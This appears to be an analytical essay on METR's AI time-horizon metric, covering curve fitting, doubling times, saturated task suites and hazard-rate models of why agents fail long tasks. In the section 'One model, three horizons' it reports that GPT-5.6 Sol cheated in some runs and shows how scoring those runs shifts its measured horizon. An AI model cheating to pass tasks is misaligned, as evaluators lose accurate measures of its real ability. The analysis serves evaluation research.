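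A shallow curve exaggerates the horizon of a strong model. Suppose a system passes 70% of two-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, its success rate falls to 50% at 5.3 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.5 and the curve still goes through the same 70% point, the rate falls to 50% at 6.5 hours, while the 80% horizon drops from 64 minutes to 57. A weak model fails most tasks, so its 50% point is at a shorter task length than most of the data, and flattening the curve tends to lower its horizon.

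Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The penalty had tended to raise the newest horizons and lower the oldest, which made the trend look a bit too steep. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which hardly matters over the thirteen doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 but matters more over a short window. If Opus 4.5's horizon had fallen by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had not changed, the doubling time calculated from those two models would have risen from 113 days to 130. The doubling times of 131 and 89 days in the January table are therefore probably slightly too short.

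METR's paper reported that regularization made little difference to the trend. It began to matter once the best models were solving most of the suite, because few harder tasks remained to determine the right-hand side of their success curves. Other modelling choices now matter for the same reason. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the success curve, and reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35% and often raised their 80% horizons, sometimes doubling them.

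### What moves the slope

The start date can make as much difference as the correction did. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The doubling time to Opus 4.5 is 151 days measured from the March version and 116 days measured from the November version. The two figures differ only because the first includes eight months with almost no measured progress. A fit that starts in 2024 also excludes those months.

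The fitted doubling time also depends on the mix of tasks, especially if the errors in human time differ between short and long tasks. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with third-party estimates of how long each fix should take. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. METR then timed people on four of the issues marked as taking under 15 minutes, for which its analysis had assumed 3.9 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. A weak model solves mostly easy issues, so if those are labelled far too short, its measured horizon is also far too short and later progress looks faster than it was. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, horizons rose about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's tasks. Four timings are weak evidence for the size of the error, but they show its direction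 fairly clearly.

TH1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days for growth since 2023, which lies within TH1's interval. That interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the tasks were new.

The fitted doubling time also depends on which models are included. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses METR's selection of 15 leading models, which includes Grok 4. Grok 4's TH1 horizon was 109 minutes, against 94 for the earlier o3, but their intervals overlap, at 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 for o3. Picking models by their measured horizons favours those that got lucky on the suite, since equally good models with unlucky results are left out. METR also doesn't test every model, and in May 2026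 its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. The models in the original study didn't all get the same help either. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting its software to o1 and another two to three on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the others.

The underlying problem is a shortage of tasks. In the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors says METR made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Error bars that are acceptable for a six-year trend are too wide for a six-month one. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, as Lee notes, runs from 5 hours to 66, a range of 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the uncertainty in this single estimate covers more than a year of progress. Opus 4.6's central estimate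 was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems, also affects the doubling time. The two authors, statisticians at UC Berkeley, used item-response theory, which test designers developed to estimate how able students are and how hard exam questions are from the same set of answers. In their version, the chance P that a system solves a task follows

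ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β·θ,

where α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is the same for every system. The difficulty is

θ = f(log₂ t) + a deviation for the task and its family,

where t is the human time. METR's curve amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and required only that it never fall. METR had tried splines as well, without improving its predictions, but it had fitted a separate one to each system. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single f to all 26 systems at once, so each part of the curve rests on far more data.

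A system's 50% horizon is the human time at which f equals α/β, so where f is nearly flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon by many minutes. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds a fifth of a unit. The improvement that takes one system's horizon from 30 minutes to an hour would then take another's from 2 minutes to about 35.

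To check that the spline wasn't fitting noise, the two statisticians divided the 79 task families into five groups, hid each group in turn and predicted its results from the other four. Their predictions were better than the straight-line ones on all twelve accuracy measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore complicates a doubling time that starts from GPT-4 in 2023 much more than one that covers only 2025.

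Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither their model nor METR's logistic fits use release dates, so neither could have built the trend into the horizons. The rescaled ability scores α account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons.

Steady growth in the ability scores can also be interpreted without reference to human time, because adding a fixed amount to α multiplies a system's odds of success on every task by the same factor. With a β of 0.6, each doubling on METR's straight-line scale multiplies those odds by about 1.8. Unlike a horizon in hours, though, this factor doesn't show how much human work a system could take over.

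The relation between a task's length and its difficulty could change again beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. If week-long tasks were barely harder than day-long ones, horizons would rise sharply even though ability was improving no faster than before, while if they were much harder, horizons would stall even as ability kept rising.

### A steady exponential, a break or a curve

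METR argues for a steady exponential mainly because it fits the data well. A straight line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons (an R² of 0.96). METR also tried linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Both fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 badly. METR thought curves with more parameters would probably overfit because there were only twelve leading models.

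A high R² is weak evidence against a change in growth rate. If a series grows at one rate for five years and at exactly double that rate for the next two, with evenly spaced points and no noise, a single straight line fitted to the logarithms still has an R² of 0.98. Almost any series that doubles a dozen times will have a high R² when fitted this way.

There is reasonable evidence that growth sped up. On TH1, o3 lies further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). On TH1.1, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the 196 days of the full series, although the TH1 interval doesn't. Neither result is a proper test for a break, because people chose to look at 2023 and 2024 after seeing the data. METR's paper recommends a formal change-point analysis, which estimates when the slope changed and tests whether the change is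 bigger than noise would produce.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for a change in growth rate in a different measure, a capability score that combines many benchmarks and underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best-fitting break is in April 2024. Scores rose by 0.352 per year before the break and 0.689 per year after it, an acceleration of 1.95 times, just short of the paper's threshold of two. The paper compares this with a possible drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, an acceleration of 1.75 times. The similarity makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the break, though both measures rely on many of the same models. Growth may have sped up again since then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a further acceleration of about 1.9 times since October 2025 on Anthropic's own benchmark index.

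A single break could explain why later windows give shorter doubling times, but so could superexponential growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before. We can't tell the two apart from the horizons. For example, five doublings over 600 days could take 120 days each, or each could take 10% less time than the last, starting at 146 days and ending at 96. Halfway through, the horizons in these two cases would differ by about 25%, much less than the uncertainty in a typical horizon, even allowing for errors that the models share. The next five doublings would take 600 days in the first case and only 354 in the second.

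Showing that growth is superexponential would not establish where it leads. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity on a finite date. It also warns that time horizons are a poor measure for studying this question, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence remain finite.

Growth could also level off. Ge and his co-authors at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

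That comparison is uneven because it measures errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. In minutes, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% counts over 3,000 times as much as missing GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of ten, so the early models barely affect the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves optimise different things. Later models also appear to have passed the sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best TH1 horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, which suggests a ceiling of three or four hours. Opus 4.5, announced five days after the last model in their data, has a TH1 horizon of almost five hours, and the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours.

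A higher ceiling is much harder to rule out. Long before its midpoint m, a sigmoid with ceiling γ and growth rate k is almost exactly

γ·e^(−km)·e^(kt),

which is an exponential. Early data determine k and the product γ·e^(−km), but not γ and m separately. With a doubling time of 120 days, a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 13 months later would give practically the same past. METR makes the same point in defence of its exponential: on the left side of the curve, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.

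Ge and colleagues' other model is harder to dismiss than their single sigmoid. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning training that began with o1. They prove that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component matures, and flattens after the last. In their fit, the language-model component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to pass its own in June 2026. TH1.1 is poorly suited to checking the second date, because METR considers its values above 16 hours unreliable and the best models had already reached that limit by May. If growth comes from a series of such components, the horizons measured so far can't show whether another one is coming.

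## What happens when models outrun the tests

A 50% time horizon is the task length beyond which a model fails more often than it succeeds. As Lee explains, METR measures it by bracketing a model's ability between easy tasks the model can solve and hard ones it can't, so the test needs both kinds. When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, the newest models already failed relatively few of its tasks. Within months, almost none of the tasks were too hard for the newest models.

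### Too few failures

Suppose a suite contains five tasks that take people about 20 hours each, and that each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6. A model judged on these five tasks alone would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours if it solved two, 32 hours if it solved three, and 99 hours if it solved four, so one lucky or faulty task can triple the result. A model that solves all five has no finite horizon, because its calculated odds of success are infinite.

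METR's actual curve uses the whole suite, which makes it steadier than this one. But the shorter tasks don't help much in measuring a strong model. It solves nearly all of them, which shows only that its horizon is much longer than they are. The rest of the estimate is extrapolation, and the correction of March 2026 showed that a slightly shallower curve gives a strong model a longer horizon.

Running the model again on the same tasks doesn't solve the problem either, so METR needs more long tasks. A model that solves a task once usually solves it every time. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.8, thirty results from six attempts at each of five tasks contain about as much information as six independent results (30 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 6).

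Because of this shortage of hard tasks, the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The result still changed at least one forecaster's mind, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above roughly 15 hours. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

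She was right to be cautious about the number. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval would mean almost no growth since Opus 4.5, while the top would mean horizons had doubled every three weeks. The result is still decent evidence that progress hadn't stalled, since the whole interval is above five hours.

METR has too few long tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon precisely. It gave the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are 16 hours or longer. METR added a warning about values above 16 hours when it added the model to its tracker in May.

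Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours falls inside the interval for Mythos Preview, but the two models aren't necessarily equal. Both attempted the same suite, so anyone with the results can compare them task by task, and an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise both estimates. This comparison can show which model is better long after the suite can no longer measure the difference in hours, but a forecast based on doubling times depends on that measurement.

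Using the 80% horizon postpones the problem. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, and METR has many more tasks around that length. Because 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, they should reach any limit two to two and a half doublings later. At one doubling every four months, the measure would stay usable eight to ten months longer. But the 80% figure comes from the same fitted curve, and METR can no longer measure the upper end of that curve well.

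### One model, three horizons

METR published three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

The lowest and highest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

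Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we drop those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the slope of the fitted curve held at 0.6, the corresponding horizons are 10, 22 and 43 hours. In a real fit, extra successes among the longest tasks also flatten the curve, which lengthens the horizon further.

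None of the three rules gives a clean measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the goal is to get the work done, since a run that cheats doesn't do it. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure is probably too low for what it can do. Leaving the runs out would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, but it seems more likely to cheat when it is stuck. In that case, dropping those runs mostly removes failures and makes the horizon too long. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a passing score, even by cheating.

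By that reasoning, the best guess for honest ability is between 11 and 71 hours. That range still spans 2.7 doublings, and it doesn't include the added uncertainty from having few long tasks.

### Longer tasks with estimated times

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called even the expanded TH1.1 suite "nearly saturated" and said that extending the method to stronger models would require still longer tasks.

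Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work. Contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour for the earlier tasks, so at those rates each 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses and failed attempts. About half of the earlier attempts failed. A hundred such tasks would cost around a million dollars. For a task that takes a working month, METR would have to find several qualified people willing to spend a month each on it.

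Kinniment and colleagues introduced the new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. The main result was that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

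Faisal's doubling time of roughly 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth in a year. It lies between the two doubling times that METR published with TH1.1, about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so it doesn't by itself suggest a new burst of growth. Newsroom America gives the first chart a doubling time of four months, not the seven that METR (2026) gives, which makes the change since that chart look smaller than it was.

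Any growth rate that spans two suites also depends on whether both would give the same model the same horizon. The switch to TH1.1 lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about 50%. If the switch to TH2 makes the newest horizons 50% too long relative to those from a year earlier, apparent tenfold growth over that year would really be 6.7-fold, and the doubling time would be 4.4 months instead of 3.6.

METR can check whether results from the two suites line up by running the same models on both, as it did for 14 of its 33 models in January. This overlap shrinks over time because companies withdraw old models, and some of the oldest would need substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools. Repeat measurements are also noisy. When METR ran the unchanged TH1 tasks on different testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The difference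 in Sonnet 4.5's average scores wasn't statistically significant, so a shift of a third in the horizon can be mostly chance.

### What estimates gain and lose

By estimating how long tasks would take a person, METR can include ones that nobody has completed under observation. The estimates can also allow for the slow people whom the timings leave out.

Estimates are also cheap, and using more tasks can offset a lot of random error. METR's margin of error for a single estimate is a factor of four, which is poor. But if the errors were independent, the average of 31 such estimates would fall within a factor of about 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time (4^(1/√31) ≈ 1.3). A single timing is more accurate than a single estimate, usually within a factor of three, and the average of three timings would be within a factor of about 1.9. Many estimated tasks could therefore easily be more accurate overall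 than a handful of timed ones.

This only works for errors that differ from task to task. People commonly underestimate how long big projects take, and if all the estimators do this, adding tasks won't help. A shared error doesn't have to be large to affect the estimated growth rate. If horizons appear to grow from 10 to 100 hours in a year, but the tasks labelled 100 hours really take 200, the true doubling time is 2.8 months instead of 3.6. If they really take 50 hours, it is 5.2 months.

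The estimates also lack some of what makes human time a useful measure. When somebody finishes a task in nine hours, we know that a person can do it and that nine hours was enough. An estimate of 100 hours is a forecast about a person who hasn't tried. The task might contain an obstacle that neither the estimator nor the task's designer has noticed, or a shortcut that makes it a two-day job, and people find these by attempting the task. This matters for claims about human-level ability, because the human times are increasingly estimated rather than measured just as models reach the task lengths that interest forecasters.

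### Working around the ceiling

One alternative is to infer horizons from a broader score. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index: among the models METR had measured, a gain of about five points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. For a model that scores E points when a reference model scores E₀, the rule gives

H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5).

A model fifteen points ahead of the reference would have a horizon eight times as long. The index can keep rising after models master METR's suite because it combines many benchmarks, some of which are still hard for those models. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index in this way and estimated that the best available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours.

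That is a reasonable guess at what a longer version of METR's old suite would show, but it assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of index points beyond the range anyone has checked. The fifteen-point lead would multiply the horizon by 13 if a doubling took four points, but by less than 6 if it took six. A horizon calculated from an index also isn't independent evidence that a model can finish week-long tasks, because a model can get the score without attempting one.

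METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

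METR gave six models an already highly optimised version of the training program and up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The human effort here is also an estimate. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately had Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which is easy to misremember and leaves little trace in the finished program.

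An error in the estimated human cost can change the expenditure horizon more than a similar error in task lengths changes a time horizon. Halving every task length only halves the time horizon. But suppose an agent with a budget of x dollars achieves a gain of k√x percent, while people with the same budget achieve x/c percent, at a cost of c dollars per percentage point. The two gains are equal when x = (ck)², so halving c cuts the expenditure horizon to a quarter. The real curves may have different shapes, but whenever an agent's returns diminish, the crossing point will be sensitive to the human estimate.

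The speedrun captures parts of planning under a budget that METR's pass-or-fail tasks leave out, because a contestant has to decide which ideas are worth an expensive experiment and when to abandon one. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. But the speedrun's final percentage doesn't separate good choices of experiment from good programming.

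### Tasks that need judgment

The open-ended work in METR's November update includes tasks that people have to judge. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

METR chose work relevant to automating AI research, a subject on which direct evidence is hard to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

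Designing an evaluation takes a lot of look-ahead. The designer has to work out how a model could pass without the ability being tested, how it could fail for an irrelevant reason, and whether anyone would learn something new from the result. It also takes knowledge of the field and a sense of which questions are worth asking. Models did badly at designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful.

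METR, however, describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, according to quotes in Newsroom America. This is compatible with the staff's verdict if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it. The models seem to have improved from plainly inadequate to marginal, but not enough to save a METR researcher any effort.

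The count of useful designs has the opposite problem from the longest tasks in TH1.1. When a model solves everything, METR can only put a lower limit on its ability, and when it solves nothing, only an upper limit. With no useful designs among twenty, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A rise from 1% to 5% in a year would be a big improvement, but a test of that size would probably miss it. The grades around the bar can show smaller changes, but nobody knows how many grades make a doubling, so they can't give a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months.

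Models performed worse than humans at evaluating philosophical arguments. This task has less to do with planning, since the model judges someone else's reasoning and doesn't choose a course of action. But it tests whether a model can tell good work from bad without an answer key. An agent on a long, open-ended project needs that ability to notice when its plan is going wrong, because no program is scoring its work.

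Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, called METR's move toward more creative evaluations a welcome change. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

A program can score thousands of attempts overnight, while METR's researchers have to read each evaluation design and may disagree about it. Their standards may also shift as the models improve, so a design that impressed them in 2025 might look routine a year later. To measure a trend, METR would need to have the same people rate old and new designs together, without knowing which model produced them, and include designs by people for comparison.

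## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that finishes four-hour tasks when its predecessor managed only one-hour tasks may be making better plans, or it may be making the same plans and carrying them out with fewer mistakes. METR's chart would climb equally fast in both cases, so whether it shows growth in planning depends on why agents fail at long tasks.

### How small errors add up

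Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of finishing is

P(success) = pⁿ.

To find the number of steps H at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives H·ln p = ln s, or

H = ln s / ln p.

With 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 69 steps. With 99.5% accuracy, it is 138 steps. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, ln p is close to −ε, so the 50% horizon is about 0.693/ε. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon.

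Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.97% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300, which is five doublings. On this model, halving the error rate every seven months would be enough to produce METR's long-run trend.

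METR measures horizons in human time, though, and the number of steps in an hour of human work depends partly on the plan. Suppose an agent takes c steps for each minute a person would need, and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Its 50% horizon in minutes is then about

0.693 / (c·ε·(1 − r)).

The horizon doubles if a more direct plan halves c, if more careful execution halves ε, or if the AI learns to repair half of all errors. Choosing a direct route is planning, and so is noticing an error and changing course during the task. We can't tell from the horizon alone which of the three improved.

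### Failing with the plan in hand

Sinha and colleagues tested how hard a task remains when the model doesn't have to plan it. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn their software named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The sequence of named words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

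The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which weren't allowed to reason in writing before answering. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, but they made mistakes when they had to do both and keep track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

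The formula's constant error rate was too optimistic for these models. Their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though the scoring checked only whether each new total followed from the last one, so earlier mistakes didn't count against later turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more false answers the history contained, the worse the model did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors.

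Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a long string of mistakes, another mistake is likely. Telling the models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably help. Hiding the older turns did, but that only works if the agent won't need the information in them later.

Earlier errors didn't lower the accuracy of models trained to reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the software deletes their old reasoning from the conversation.

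The researchers then gave the leading models of 2025 many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the step formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Grok 4 about one in 1,700.

On METR's original suite, GPT-5's time horizon was only about a quarter longer than Grok 4's, at 138 minutes against 109. If execution were all that mattered, GPT-5's nearly sixfold advantage at adding numbers should have made its horizon nearly six times as long. METR's error bars are wide and adding numbers is a narrow kind of execution, but something besides the rate of execution errors seems to limit how far these models get on METR's tasks.

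Execution errors can also damage planning in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Some agents misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output, or blamed a failure on the wrong cause and planned their next moves accordingly. These percentages are rough because they come from the team's own reading of other people's notes.

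METR credits part of the growth in horizons to agents adapting better to their mistakes, which means a higher r in the formula above. METR's staff read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that an early GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Later agents did this less, but still struggled when they had to look for information or got no clear feedback.

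The effect of a mistake also depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length and finds that success falls roughly geometrically, as pⁿ does. For every model, the decline was steepest on a task in which one wrong edit spoils everything after it. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Mistakes seldom have serious consequences in METR's tasks, so agents should have longer horizons on them than on work where mistakes can't be undone.

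### Ord's half-life

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, but the same reasoning works with minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows a tool from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task, given none so far. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that each AI system has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

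P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. The formula is the one for radioactive decay, and h is the system's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If a system has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why it can't do a two-day job by doing a one-day job twice.

The model also predicts that the horizon at any other success rate s is h·log₂(1/s). The 80% horizon should be 0.322h, the 90% horizon about h/7 and the 99% horizon about h/69. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

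Some good evidence supports Ord's model. He judged that it fitted six systems about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, even though it has one adjustable number per system and METR's has two, but he compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test. The model also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days), since halving the hazard rate doubles both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes.

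People didn't fit the model. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which under the model implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from failed subtasks. He also warned that the human results combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

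### Four hours and 49 minutes, or 27 minutes

Ord's formula overestimates Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on METR's original suite. It predicts 93 minutes, which is 0.322 times the model's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, but METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gives only 27 minutes.

Both numbers are uncertain. The interval for the 50% horizon starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's software also made every curve slightly too shallow at the time, which tends to lower the 80% figure. But even twice the reported 80% figure would be far short of 93 minutes.

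METR attributed the gap to Opus 4.5's unusually good results on longer tasks, which flattened its success curve. According to comments on the announcement, it passed about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate can't produce a success rate that rises with task length. The commenters also pointed out that the two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly about cybersecurity. Opus 4.5 may just have been worse at cybersecurity than at the longer tasks, in which case the rise reflects METR's mix of tasks rather than how an agent's chance of failing changes during a task.

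### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull curve, the standard next step in survival analysis when a constant hazard looks too simple. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as the risk of death does after birth.

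Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that agents that get through the early part of a task usually overcome later problems, and that this is even more true of people. More capable models had lower hazards overall but not lower values of k, so they failed less often, but the way their failures were spread over a task was no closer to the human pattern. He cautioned that the data were limited, especially for weak models that fail almost at once.

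This result led Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Opus 4.5 still didn't fit well. A k of 0.6 gives it an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and matching the estimated 27 minutes requires a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Hamilton to find an unusually low, human-like k for Opus 4.5, but it was similar to other models'. Ord was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise.

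The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a very large one far from it. The table shows what three curves imply for a system with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The Weibull curve uses a k of 0.6, and METR's logistic curve uses a typical slope of 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 3% |
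| Weibull | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 16% |
| METR's logistic | 58 minutes | 86 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and logistic curves predict higher success rates on very long tasks, and lower ones on short tasks, than a constant hazard does. Neither curve clearly fits the data better. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, with the logistic slightly better overall. But in Ord's comparison, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

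### Two tasks behind one curve

Hamilton and Ord treated the fitted curve as describing what happens to an agent during a task. But the one-hour and ten-hour results come from different tasks, which may differ in more than length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the hazard can appear to fall across a set of tasks even if it never falls within any of them.

In a hypothetical example, an easy task and a hard task each have a one-hour version and a two-hour version with twice as much of the same work. An agent has a 90% chance of getting through any hour of the easy task and a 10% chance of getting through any hour of the hard one.

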